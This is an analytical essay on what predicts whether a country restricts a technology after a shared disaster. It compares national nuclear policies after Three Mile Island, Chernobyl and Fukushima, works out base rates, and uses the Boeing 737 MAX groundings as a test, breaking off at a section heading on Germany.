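# What predicts whether a country restricts a technology after a shared disaster

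## The question, the accidents compared and the five factors

Governments that use the same technology often react differently to the same accident. The standard example is the nuclear accident at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011. Germany's government, which had earlier committed itself to nuclear power, temporarily shut its older reactors and then adopted a phase-out, a legal commitment to stop using a technology by a set date. The British government kept its plan to generate more nuclear power. *The impact of the Fukushima nuclear accident on European energy policy* tries to explain this difference. France also remained a firm supporter, while Italy shelved its plans for new plants, according to *Europe's responses to Fukushima*, a study by the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank. Müller and Thurner (2017), in *Nuclear Energy in Western Europe*, call the result a "bifurcation", in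 which many countries kept their existing policies and others reversed them.

To forecast whether a country will restrict a technology after a shared disaster, we need to know which features of a country affect that decision. A shared disaster is an accident or failure that governments in many countries learn of at the same time, and that involves a technology they also use or could use. A restriction is a binding state decision that halts, bans, phases out or limits the technology. Nuclear power offers unusually good evidence because it has had three large accidents of this kind in 32 years.

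### The three accidents

On 28 March 1979, pumps failed in the non-nuclear part of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, letting cooling water escape as steam, but the control-room instruments showed the valve as closed. The operators could not tell how much water covered the core and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Very little radiation got out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that about 2 million people in the area received an average dose of 1 millirem above the usual background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable health effects but describes sweeping changes to American rules on plant design, operator training and emergency planning.

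Chernobyl was a far worse disaster. On 26 April 1986 a power surge during a systems test destroyed Unit 4 of the plant, in Soviet Ukraine. The fire lasted ten days, and the release contaminated more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe, mostly in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. Radiation killed 28 of the site's 600 workers within four months, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Accident*, and two others died within hours from other causes. The Soviet and later the Russian authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in 1986 and another 220,000 in the years after. The clear harm to the public was thyroid cancer in people exposed as children, many of them through contaminated milk. The UN Information Service's *New Report on Health Effects due to Radiation from the Chernobyl Accident* (2011) gives more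 than 6,000 cases and 15 deaths by 2005.

At Fukushima the cause came from outside the plant. The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 killed more than 20,000 people in Japan and left the Fukushima Daiichi station without off-site or on-site electrical power. Three of its six reactors suffered severe core damage and released very large amounts of radioactive material over a prolonged period. The UN Information Service (2021) reported that, ten years later, the UN's scientific committee on radiation knew of no harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation from the accident, and thought any future rise in cancer was unlikely to be detectable.

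Experts convened by two international nuclear agencies designed the seven-level International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale to rate the severity of such events. The Hong Kong Observatory lists Chernobyl and Fukushima at level 7, the highest, and Three Mile Island at level 5. La Radioactivité's *The severity scale of nuclear accidents* notes that the scale came into use only after Chernobyl, so the ratings for Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl (1986) are retrospective. Level 7 covers a wide range of release sizes. Japan's Ministry of the Environment puts the Chernobyl release at 5,200 petabecquerels (a measure of radioactivity) and the Fukushima release at 770, about a seventh as much.

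Forecasters should not rely heavily on these figures. Fukushima did far less radiation damage than Chernobyl, yet it led Germany to reverse its nuclear policy. More importantly, the German and French governments were responding to the same accident, so its severity cannot explain why they disagreed.

### Why an accident abroad makes a useful comparison

If one country bans a technology after one accident and another keeps it after a different accident, the difference could come from the countries or the accidents, and there is no way to tell which. If both countries react to the same accident somewhere else, the difference must come mainly from the countries. The country where the accident happened must be excluded from this comparison, because only it has the ruined plant and the evacuees. Dei, Locatelli and colleagues, in *Same events, different trajectories*, extend this reasoning from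 Chernobyl and Fukushima to the oil crises, to which countries also responded with very different nuclear policies.

The clearest early use of this logic is Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), which compared West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland after Chernobyl to test whether a sudden grievance is enough to produce protest. If it were, similar protests should have followed in all four countries. They counted the anti-nuclear protests reported in one national newspaper per country. Protest surged in West Germany and rose more modestly in Switzerland. France had a few more protests but no significant increase in participation, and the Netherlands had no increase at all. Officials also responded differently. In Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, children were not allowed on the grass and lettuces were not harvested, while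 across the bridge, around Strasbourg, the French authorities declared similar lettuces harmless.

The first difficulty with the comparison is that fallout differed between countries. Average radiation doses in the year after Chernobyl were highest in countries such as Austria, Finland and Italy, intermediate in West Germany, Switzerland and Sweden, and low in France, the United Kingdom, Denmark and the Netherlands. Koopmans and Duyvendak set these differences aside because the weather kept moving the contamination and nobody could assess it reliably in the first weeks. Some regions of France recorded up to four hundred times the normal level. Setting the differences aside seems a little quick, because participation in protests rose in the two of their four countries with the higher doses, so the dose could partly explain the rise. Local protests are better evidence against that explanation.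 Germans demonstrated in large numbers at Brokdorf, in an area with little fallout, and they marched in Saarbrücken against the French power station at Cattenom, which went unchallenged in France.

The second difficulty is reactor type. Chernobyl's reactors were Soviet RBMKs, which used graphite to sustain the chain reaction. According to PNNL, an American national laboratory, the most significant difference between the RBMK and most of the world's plants is that the RBMK lacks a massive steel and concrete containment structure. Such a structure kept in virtually all the radiation at Three Mile Island. Western governments could therefore argue that Chernobyl had little bearing on their own plants, and the NRC concluded in 1989 that Chernobyl did not require immediate changes to American regulations.

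But the French and West German governments both used this argument, and only the French one persuaded its public. In West Germany, several state and local governments contradicted the federal line by banning fresh vegetables and closing playgrounds. Reactor design does not help explain the difference between France and West Germany, though it mattered a good deal for countries that owned the same model as Chernobyl's. Lithuania closed its two RBMKs, in 2004 and 2009, as a condition of joining the European Union.

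The 2011 Fukushima accident is probably the better test for a comparison within Western Europe. It mostly avoids the fallout problem, because Japan is too far away for radiation to have affected Germany and France differently. An earthquake and tsunami on that scale are also unlikely in either country.

Even a shared accident reaches each country at a different moment in its politics. When Chernobyl exploded, the Netherlands was about to hold a national election. West Germans were campaigning against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and the campaign had drawn 80,000 demonstrators less than a month earlier. A forecaster has to measure circumstances like these, among other things, but because they change, a country's reaction to one accident may be a poor guide to its reaction to the next.

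Another difficulty is that with only four countries and half a dozen plausible causes, several explanations will fit the record about equally well. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* compared 18 industrialised countries before Chernobyl, using both statistics and case studies. It found that public opinion, conflict within the elite, political institutions and the viability of the movement's goals all affected nuclear programmes. Which political conditions mattered depended on what the movement was asking for, so a result about stopping new plants may not apply to closing old ones.

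### Focusing events and policy windows

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event, such as a disaster, that moves an issue up a government's agenda. Such events reveal harms, mobilise people and can open what the American political scientist John Kingdon called a policy window, a short period in which advocates have a real chance of changing policy. In Kingdon's account, problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately, like three streams, and a window opens when they come together. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* traces the idea of focusing events to Kingdon's work and adds that such events work differently at different times and in different policy areas.

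Thomas Birkland has done the most to make the idea testable. In *After Disaster*, he compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and asked why only some change the agenda and eventually policy. He later argued in a conference paper that Kingdon's original notion was too broad, and that most of the literature had kept only its narrower sense of a sudden, unpredictable event that pushes everything else off the agenda.

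Fukushima was as much a focusing event in London as in Berlin by any of these definitions. The theory explains well why both governments were suddenly discussing reactor safety in the spring of 2011, but it explains much less well why only one of them then changed its policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a related weakness in Kingdon's framework, which has trouble explaining why policies often stay the same for long periods. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offer one explanation, the "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who has institutional access to it. French nuclear policy in 1986 looks like an example. All the major parties supported nuclear power, and almost no one challenged the authorities' claim that the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border.

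So an accident alone gives good grounds for forecasting debate, and probably an official review. A forecast of restriction needs information about the country.

### From Kitschelt's four democracies to five factors

Most later research on which information matters starts from Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compares anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. These countries were well suited to comparison because their alliances in favour of nuclear power were very similar early on. Kitschelt sorted them by how open the political system was to new demands and how able the state was to carry out the policies it had chosen.

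Sweden and the United States had open political systems, while France and West Germany had closed ones. Sweden and France had states that were strong in carrying out policy, and the other two had weak ones. Opponents of nuclear power worked mainly through parties, hearings and votes in open systems and turned more to confrontation in closed ones. A strong state could push its nuclear programme through, as France did, or change course once its politics had shifted, as Sweden did. In a weak state, opponents could delay projects they could not cancel.

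The student movements of the late 1960s make the argument more convincing because they had already followed the same pattern, with more militancy in West Germany and France than in Sweden or the United States. The difference therefore did not begin with nuclear power. Kitschelt also strengthens the argument by considering a rival explanation, that governments shield nuclear power from protest where the national energy industry is weak, especially where it lacks strong oil companies. This explanation fits France and the United States but not West Germany and Sweden, which retreated from a full commitment to nuclear power despite their comparatively weak energy industries.

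The study has two limits for a forecaster. It explains what protest movements achieved over a decade or more, not how a government responds to an accident within weeks. It also relies on political structures, which change slowly. Germany had the same constitution, courts and federal system before and after March 2011, yet its policy reversed, so something that changes faster must be part of the explanation.

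Müller and Thurner (2017), in *Understanding Policy Reversals and Policy Stability*, build on Kitschelt and add several such things. Their list of possible causes includes anti-nuclear movements, public opinion, the openness of the electoral and federal systems, parties' pursuit of votes and office, parties' principles, the demands of energy and climate policy, accidents, and the money a country has already invested in nuclear power. Most of this reduces to five factors that an outsider can assess for a given country:

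- Industrial stake: the more a country would lose in output, jobs, exports, investment or military capacity, the less likely it is to restrict the technology.
- Substitutes: a restriction is more likely where the country can get the same service another way, in time and at a bearable cost, and more likely still where a rival industry would gain from it.
- Opposition: a movement, a party or a sceptical public that was already organised against the technology before the accident makes a restriction more likely.
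- Veto points: each stage at which an upper house, a court or a president can block a decision makes a new restriction less likely.
- Electoral timing: a close election soon after the accident makes a restriction more likely if the government stands to lose votes by defending the technology.

The direction of the fourth factor is the least certain. Institutions that can block a ban can often block a new power station too, so a country with many veto points might never pass a phase-out and still build very few stations. West German federalism also seems to have strengthened the reaction to Chernobyl in 1986.

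No single factor determines whether a country restricts a technology. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative study of public opinion, protest and Green parties, argues that neither a critical public nor sizeable protest is enough to bring about anti-nuclear policy change. The factors also affect one another. For instance, a large industry employs voters, and an organised opposition can make an otherwise safe election dangerous, so a forecaster who adds up five separate scores will count some of the same evidence twice.

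## Define the restriction and set a base rate

After Fukushima, China stopped approving new reactors for more than a year, but it more than doubled its nuclear capacity between 2012 and 2015. Whether China restricted nuclear power depends on what we count as a restriction and when we check. A forecaster has to settle both points before calculating a base rate, because the share of countries that restricted nuclear power after Fukushima can be close to 100% or close to zero depending on these choices.

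### A ladder of outcomes

Governments have six main responses to an accident, in rough order of severity:

| Outcome | What the state does | Example after Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review | Orders inspections or stress tests while use continues | Nearly every country with reactors |
| Tighter standards | Makes operators upgrade plants in order to keep running them | United States, South Korea |
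| Moratorium | Temporarily halts approvals, building or operation | China |
| Ban on new building | Rules out new plants but leaves existing ones alone | Italy |
| Phase-out with a date | Commits the country to end use by a set date | Germany, by the end of 2022 |
| Immediate closure | Ends the operation of some or all plants at once | Germany, eight reactors |

Only the last four count as restrictions. Tighter standards bind the operators, but the technology stays in use.

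The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, whose members are mostly rich democracies, published the fullest record of these responses, *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* (2017). Countries with operating plants launched safety reviews immediately. Counting these reviews as restrictions, a common error, would put the rate near 100%. Reviews are also a poor predictor of later restrictions. Regulators in Taiwan and Switzerland concluded that their reactors could keep running, and reviewers in South Korea and Mexico reached similar conclusions, but the governments of Taiwan and Switzerland planned phase-outs anyway.

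Tighter standards are harder to classify, because they can close a plant without a ban. In March 2015 Japanese utilities announced the permanent closure of five reactors that were too old and small to justify the cost of the upgrades required by new rules. The French operator EDF included its post-Fukushima upgrades in a programme to run reactors for up to 60 years, and they made up less than a fifth of the programme's cost. To capture cases like Japan's, a forecaster would need to ask about closures as well as laws. Such reactions also occur outside nuclear power. *Policy Shock*, edited by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), includes a chapter on the three nuclear accidents, *Recalibrating Risks of Nuclear Power*, alongside work on oil spills and financial crises.

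The ladder ranks decisions by type, not size. China's moratorium suspended approvals for as many as 25 planned reactors, while the Swiss government's decision against new building stopped three. China resumed approvals in late 2012, though more slowly and only for designs that met its new standards. A forecast question therefore needs a deadline as well as an outcome, because China had a moratorium in force in the summer of 2011 but not two years later.

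### Separating the accident from other causes

The Nuclear Energy Agency also tried to work out which changes the accident had caused. Robert Vance and David Henderson, who drafted the study, reviewed news articles, press releases and material from member governments. The study covers about six years because a few key countries were slow to decide. For each country, they compared the government's decisions with the projections of nuclear capacity to 2035 in successive editions of the "Red Book", a joint publication with the IAEA, and asked whether any fall in projected capacity looked like a response to the accident.

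The low estimate of world capacity in 2035 fell from 540 gigawatts in the 2011 edition of the projections to 399 in the 2014 edition, but much of the decline had other causes. American projects had to compete with cheap natural gas, and Russia scaled back its plans between 2008 and 2012 for economic reasons. Vietnam cancelled its first reactors in 2016, citing cheaper coal and slower growth in electricity demand. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that the accident directly changed little outside Japan, Taiwan and some countries in Western Europe. Countries committed to nuclear power generally stayed committed, and those with plans to phase it out sped them up.

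How much Germany restricted nuclear power after the accident depends on the starting point for the comparison. A 2002 law had already capped each reactor's output at the equivalent of an average life of 32 years. An amendment in December 2010 extended this by 12 years on average, and in July 2011 parliament voted for a faster exit, with the last reactors closing by the end of 2022. The Red Book's projections for Germany hardly differ between the 2009 and 2014 editions, so comparing them would show almost no effect. Compared with the law just before the accident, the change was large. Eight reactors never restarted, and the other nine lost their extensions. The Agency is right to call the German effect only an issue of timing, but timing is most of what matters in a phase-out.

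Another common error is to credit an accident with closures a government had already decided on, as in Belgium. A 2003 law limited all seven Belgian reactors to 40 years. In 2009 the government announced that the three oldest would get ten more years, but it never amended the law, and after Fukushima it put the plan on hold. The Agency lists this among the most clear-cut decisions that followed the accident. Yet the law was the same before and after March 2011, and by the end of 2015 all three reactors had permission to run until 2025.

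The Agency's method has no comparison group and relies on the reasons governments gave in public, which may not be the real ones. The Agency also exists partly to help its members develop nuclear energy, so it has some interest in finding that an accident changed little. But its country accounts are detailed enough for a sceptical reader to count the cases again.

### Studies that measure a different outcome

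Another approach is to measure the capacity of the reactors that each country begins to build each year. Csereklyei (2014) did this for 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 in *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*. Three Mile Island did not reduce construction starts worldwide, though it had a lasting effect in the United States. Chernobyl reduced them worldwide, but the effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years.

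An earlier version, Csereklyei's working paper *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2013), gives the details. The model predicts a country's construction starts from its starts and energy consumption in the previous year, and includes fixed differences between countries and a variable for each accident. Because nobody knows in advance how long an accident's effect lasts, Csereklyei tried every possible combination of durations, running 30,504 regressions per country, and kept the one that fitted best. In the pooled results, the coefficient is −0.02 for Three Mile Island, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.82 for Chernobyl. The model works in logarithms, so −0.82 means a fall of about 56%, although Csereklyei reads it as 82% more new capacity per year without Chernobyl. With a time trend added, the Chernobyl coefficient is −0.54 and the fall is about 42%.

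The direction of the Chernobyl result is more believable than its size. Choosing each duration for its fit and then testing it on the same data makes a significant result more likely. Some of the country results are also odd, as Csereklyei acknowledges. In the model, a 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland held back Chinese reactor building until 2004. The estimated fall in France after Chernobyl is very large, but by the mid-1980s France already got about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power and sometimes had more capacity than it needed.

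What Csereklyei calls lock-in is more useful for forecasting. Countries that started building reactors in one year tended to start building more the next, even after allowing for energy demand. This is a reason to begin with a low estimate of the chance of restriction for any country with an active building programme.

However, construction starts and legal restrictions can suggest opposite conclusions about whether a country restricted a technology. The United States passed no explicit law against nuclear power after Three Mile Island, yet no new construction began there for about thirty years. Sweden held a referendum after the same accident and decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but about two-thirds of its plants were still running at the end of that year. A forecaster who correctly predicted each country's legal decision would therefore have been badly wrong about what happened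 to its reactors.

*Do we need disasters to adopt more environmental policies?* (Emam et al., 2020) counts the renewable energy policies in force each year in 34 OECD countries from 1980 to 2015, a measure even further from restriction. The count rose after a smaller nuclear accident in Ibaraki, Japan, in 1999 and, in most of the paper's models, after Fukushima. The paper finds no robust rise after Chernobyl and estimates that the effect of a shock fades after about seven years.

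Surprisingly, an accident at level 4 on the international scale shows a firmer effect than Chernobyl, at level 7. One likely explanation is that each accident happened in the same year for every country, so the method cannot easily separate its effect from other changes around that time, including changes in the technology itself. Emam and colleagues also point out that renewable energy was not yet a realistic replacement in 1986. Their study counts green policies, such as a new subsidy for wind power, which do not necessarily restrict nuclear power. Chernobyl has a large effect in Csereklyei's results and almost none in theirs, but the two studies could both be right because Csereklyei's counts reactors instead.

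### A base rate for Fukushima

To work out a base rate we need a list of countries that restricted the technology and a list of countries that could have. The outcome here is a phase-out, and Japan is left out because the accident happened there. On a generous reading, four governments adopted, announced or sped up a phase-out in 2011:

- Germany passed its accelerated phase-out in July.
- Belgium shelved its planned extensions, which left the 2003 phase-out law in force.
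- Switzerland's Cabinet cancelled the approval process for replacement reactors and proposed to close the existing five after 50 years of operation, between 2019 and 2034. This was still not law in early 2017.
- Taiwan's government released an energy plan in November to close its six operating reactors as they reached 40 years, between 2018 and 2025.

Italy is not on the list because it had no reactors left to phase out. Its voters rejected a return to nuclear power in June 2011, which counts as a ban on building new reactors.

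The most obvious denominator is the number of countries with reactors. The IAEA's *International Status and Prospects of Nuclear Power* (2010) lists 29 as of August 2010 and includes Taiwan's six reactors in a separate note. Adding Taiwan and removing Japan leaves 29 governments, so the rate is four in 29, or 14%.

A forecast about a democracy might use a base rate drawn only from democracies. The OECD describes its members as democracies, and 17 of them besides Japan had reactors. Three of those 17 restricted nuclear power, a rate of 18%. OECD membership is a crude test of democracy because it leaves out Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, India, Romania, South Africa and Taiwan. Adding these seven, of which only Taiwan restricted nuclear power, makes the rate four in 24, or 17%.

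Countries planning their first reactor need a separate base rate, because none of the four phase-outs was in a newcomer country. For a newcomer, the equivalent restriction is dropping its plans. MercoPress (2012) reported an IAEA count of 34 potential newcomers in 2010 and 29 in 2012. Kuwait abandoned four planned reactors in response to the accident, and Cambodia reportedly cancelled a feasibility study, citing both Chernobyl and Fukushima. If both were among the 34, the rate is 6%. Adding Albania, Bahrain and Thailand, which only postponed their plans, raises it to 15%. The net fall from 34 to 29 is also 15%, but this is probably a coincidence, since countries can join or leave such a list for many reasons.

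The widest group is the "about 50 countries" that the World Energy Council described as operating, building or considering nuclear power.

| Group, without Japan | Number | Generous count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments with reactors | 29 | 4 (14%) | 1 (3%) |
| OECD members with reactors | 17 | 3 (18%) | 1 (6%) |
| Wider group of democracies with reactors | 24 | 4 (17%) | 1 (4%) |
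| Operating, building or considering | about 50 | 4 (8%) | 1 (2%) |
| Potential newcomers | 34 | 5 dropped or postponed plans (15%) | 2 dropped plans (6%) |

Among countries with reactors, the strict count includes only those that, by the end of 2011, had passed a law to close their reactors earlier than the law in force on the day before the accident required. Only Germany qualifies. Changing the denominator moves the generous rate by a factor of about two, from 8% to 18%, while changing the definition of the outcome moves it by a factor of three or four. Forecasters who disagree about a probability should first check that they are predicting the same outcome.

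Immediate closure is just as rare. The IAEA's *Nuclear Technology Review 2012* counted 13 permanent reactor shutdowns in 2011. According to Business Recorder, 12 of them were in two countries, with eight in Germany and four in Japan. Csereklyei noted that no country immediately shut down running plants after Three Mile Island or Chernobyl.

These rates come from very few cases. A standard 95% interval for four in 29 is roughly 5% to 30%, and it is probably too narrow because the four decisions were not independent. Three came from Germany and two of its neighbours. For a democracy with reactors, a reasonable starting estimate is perhaps a 15% to 20% chance that the government will announce or speed up a phase-out within a year, and about a 5% chance that it will pass a law bringing closures forward.

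The starting estimate should be higher for a country that already has a phase-out law. Germany and Belgium both had one and had been relaxing it shortly before the accident, so their governments could restrict nuclear power by going back to an earlier policy. Switzerland and Taiwan had to develop a new policy, and neither had enacted its plan by the end of 2011.

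## Measure the domestic industry's stake

The starting estimate of 15% to 20% is the same for every democracy with reactors, but some would lose far more than others by giving theirs up. A country's industrial stake is how much it would lose.

A ban badly hurts a few companies, their workers and the towns around their plants, while everyone else gains only a slightly lower chance of an accident. Those it hurts therefore have much stronger reasons to organise. In Japan, nine private electricity companies worked with the ministries that sponsored them and the politicians who protected them. *Dynamics of Nuclear Power Policy in the Post-Fukushima Era*, a comparison of Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, calls this alliance an "iron triangle".

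Money already spent matters too. A finished reactor can run for decades, so closing it early wastes much of what its owner paid and brings forward the cost of dismantling it. Italy closed its plants after Chernobyl, and Dei and colleagues quote a 2019 estimate that dismantling them had already cost €3.8 billion, with still no site for the waste. They use the historian Thomas Hughes's term "momentum" for a technology's growing resistance to change as it accumulates capital, skilled staff and organisations. A planned reactor has little momentum, so the industry's stake should protect running plants better than plans for new ones.

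Sometimes the state itself owns or exports the technology. A restriction would then impose losses on the state, and its safety regulator has to judge the government's own product. The risk is visible in France, where a scandal at the Le Creusot forge of Framatome, a state-controlled reactor builder, revealed manufacturing defects and falsified quality checks in key reactor components. Dei and colleagues link such failures to the close relationship between the French state and its nuclear industry.

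### What to look up before the event

A forecaster can find five measures in public sources before any accident happens:

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supply | How much output the country would have to replace | Whether a replacement exists, and how old the plants are |
| Jobs | How many workers would lose | Where they live, and what host towns receive in subsidies |
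| Exports | Whether foreign sales depend on support at home | The difference between signed contracts and hopes |
| State ownership | Whether the government bears the loss | What the governing party wants |
| Military links | Whether the armed forces need the same skills and suppliers | How much they still need them |

Share of supply is the easiest measure to find, but it is a poor guide by itself. Nuclear power provides about two-thirds of France's electricity and about 15% of Britain's, and both countries kept it. It once provided up to 30% of Germany's and never more than 4.6% of Italy's, and both gave it up. A forecaster relying on share alone would have thought Germany more likely than Britain to keep nuclear power.

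Military links correctly predict the outcome in these four countries, because France and Britain have nuclear weapons and the other two do not. Britain built its first large nuclear plant, opened at Calder Hall in 1956, to supply the military with plutonium. Dei and colleagues argue that such links gave civilian programmes secure suppliers, trained workers and steady public money.

The wider evidence that nuclear weapons made a phase-out less likely is weak. Of the 29 governments with reactors, seven had nuclear weapons, and none of those seven chose a phase-out in 2011. Four of the other 22 did, but if weapons made no difference, all four phase-outs would still have fallen in that group about 31% of the time.

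National job figures may not show how heavily a town depends on an industry. In 2005 the South Korean government and its electricity company offered US$250 million to any city that would host a radioactive waste store. Four cities applied, and 89.5% of voters in the winning city, Kyeongju, supported the project. A few thousand jobs in a town like Kyeongju could matter more politically than the same number spread across a capital.

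Export figures also need checking, because they may include deals that haven't been won. After Fukushima, Japanese companies won a US$22 billion deal for a nuclear plant in Turkey, and press reports valued a possible agreement with India at US$69 billion or more. Prospective sales can still influence a government, because foreign buyers may doubt a product that its home country is abandoning.

### France

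In 1973 France depended on oil about as heavily as Italy did (69% against 75%), but only France responded with a very large nuclear programme. The government directed capital and loan guarantees to the state-owned electricity company EDF, which kept costs down by repeating standard designs. The state also came to control Framatome and the fuel company Orano, so the ministers who set energy policy also controlled the main companies that depended on it.

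This arrangement survived changes of government. François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981 on what Dialogue Earth calls an apparent promise to stop building nuclear plants, but France ordered about ten more over the next six years. The programme also continued after Chernobyl.

After Fukushima, President Nicolas Sarkozy stood by nuclear power. The K=1 Project's *France* defends that choice by arguing that the country could not sustain the loss of thousands of jobs. But by November 2011 his Socialist challenger, François Hollande, was promising to close 20 reactors, and Hollande won the 2012 election. A 2015 law required nuclear power's share of electricity to fall from 75% to 50% by 2025 and capped nuclear capacity at 63.2 gigawatts.

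Even France, which has perhaps the largest stake in nuclear power of any country, restricted it within about four years of the disaster by adopting a binding limit on capacity. However, the limit was roughly equal to the capacity France already had, so it would force an old reactor to close only when a new one opened. *Can France Move Away From Nuclear Energy* (2018) notes that no reactor closed during Hollande's presidency.

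Later governments reversed the restriction. In 2019 they postponed the 50% target to 2035, and in 2023 they abandoned it, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France*, an industry account. In February 2022 France announced plans for six new reactors. S&P Global's *France unveils PPE3 energy roadmap for 650 TWh carbon-free power by 2035* (2026) reports that the national energy plan of February 2026 includes all six and cuts the targets for wind and solar power. The plan also drops the rest of an earlier plan to close 14 reactors. In March 2026 EDF committed to building the six new reactors for €72.8 billion.

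The industry's stake explains well why the 2015 law led to so few closures, but it cannot explain why French policy went from expansion to a cap and back, because the nuclear industry was huge throughout. The cap came from a change of ruling party, and the return to building came with new worries about energy security and the climate. The French case also cannot separate the effect of stake from that of centralised government, which Dei and colleagues consider at least as important. A French president facing a weaker industry might have resisted the pressure after Fukushima just as easily.

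### Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

*Dynamics of Nuclear Power Policy in the Post-Fukushima Era* concludes that a large change of policy needed two conditions. The first was a simple "interest structure", meaning that the state controlled nuclear power and there was no export business to defend. The second was activism that reached national politics and put pressure on both pro-nuclear and anti-nuclear parties.

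Taiwan met both conditions. Its state-owned electricity company, Taipower, ran all the reactors and exported none. The opposition Democratic Progressive Party had long opposed nuclear power, but when it won the presidency in 2000 it held less than a third of the legislature and failed to stop the island's fourth plant. After Fukushima, anti-nuclear activists kept some distance from the party and won over several politicians from the ruling Kuomintang, which had always supported nuclear power. In 2014 a veteran of the democracy movement went on hunger strike and protesters clashed with police. The Kuomintang government then froze the almost finished plant.

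Japan met only the second condition. Housewives, students and middle-class workers joined the rallies, and no reactor ran between September 2013 and August 2015. But the private utilities kept their allies, and the pro-nuclear Liberal Democratic Party won a landslide in December 2012. The new government promoted reactor exports and planned for nuclear power to supply 20% to 22% of electricity by 2030. Japan restarted the world's largest nuclear plant in February 2026, according to GPS Daily's *France bets on nuclear power to phase out fossil fuels*.

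The state controlled the electricity company in South Korea, as it did in Taiwan, but South Korea had also won a US$20.4 billion contract in 2009 to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates. South Korean protests stayed mostly local, over where to put plants and waste, and neither main party took up the cause. Of the three countries, South Korea changed its policy the least.

We should discount Japan here because the accident happened there. That leaves Taiwan, which had no exports and strong national activism, and South Korea, which had exports and weak activism. Because the two countries differed in both ways, we cannot tell from this comparison which difference mattered. The study's two conditions also came from the same three cases they are used to explain.

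State ownership seems to have protected nuclear power in France. Its effect probably depends on what the government wants, because ownership gives the government control. French governments mostly wanted reactors. In Taiwan, state ownership meant that activists had a single opponent, and once it gave way there was no private company left to fight. A forecaster should therefore treat state ownership as strengthening whatever the governing party prefers, rather than as automatic protection for the industry.

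In South Korea after 2017, the nuclear industry's stake did not keep a phase-out off the agenda, but the government left reactor construction and exports largely alone. President Moon Jae-in personally favoured a gradual phase-out, and his government adopted that aim although the industry had not shrunk. It still accepted a public committee's advice to finish two reactors at Sin-gori, and it never ruled out selling plants abroad. The opposition objected that no country would buy Korean reactors if South Korea was using fewer of them itself.

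### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation offers a test outside nuclear power. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, which is a moratorium, in this order:

| March 2019 | Authorities that grounded or banned the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China, then Indonesia |
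| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, India, the EU's aviation agency |
| 13 March | Hong Kong, New Zealand, Canada, the United States |
| 14 March | Japan, Russia, Taiwan |

The United States, where Boeing makes the 737 MAX, was among the last countries to ground it. Wallace writes in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation* that every other country had already acted, but the United States was not quite last. The delay was unusual because the regulator in the manufacturer's home country normally leads, as CAPA's *Aviation safety regulators may diverge over Boeing 737 MAX's return* explains.

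The domestic industry's stake is an obvious explanation for why the United States grounded the Boeing 737 Max later than other countries. Boeing was the largest American exporter, and on 12 March its chief executive telephoned President Trump to defend the aircraft, according to Palazzo and Whitley (2019), in *Boeing 737 Max Is Grounded Across the World*. Foreign regulators had less to lose. China, which was developing a rival jet, acted first even though its airlines had 96 of the aircraft, about a quarter of all those delivered. So if stake did cause the American delay, it was a stake in making the aircraft rather than flying it.

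The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave a different explanation, saying it was waiting for data. The Transportation Department's inspector general later reviewed the agency's emails from 10 to 13 March and found support for that explanation. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that the FAA received preliminary flight data on 11 March but could not compare it properly with the data from the first crash. Some of the early information suggested a different cause. The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites new evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking, which together showed similarities between the two flights.

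Other regulators acted on less evidence. EASA, the EU's aviation agency, called its suspension precautionary and said it was too early to draw conclusions about the cause. New satellite information had also influenced European officials, a day before the Americans acted on such evidence. Engineers at the FAA had recommended a grounding, and one estimated in an unfinished analysis that the risk was more than 13 times the agency's limit. According to NBC San Diego, an FAA official said this suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. Managers never reviewed the analysis.

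So the data explain the timing of the FAA's decision better than they explain why the agency demanded more evidence than other regulators did. The inspector general found that waiting was the agency's usual practice, so pressure from Boeing isn't needed to explain it, though a close relationship with a large manufacturer could have shaped that practice. Two other facts count against the domestic industry's stake as an explanation. Canada did not make the aircraft, yet it grounded it only hours before the United States did. In 2013, when batteries failed on Boeing's 787, foreign authorities largely followed the American lead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Across the globe, a question of air safety becomes a question of American leadership* (2019).

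Even if the domestic industry's stake explains the whole delay, the United States grounded the Boeing aircraft only two days after China did, and it imposed the same restriction as everyone else. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, more than two years before China did. A grounding is also much easier to accept than a phase-out, because airlines have other aircraft and the manufacturer can fix the fault.

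### Germany and what stake predicts

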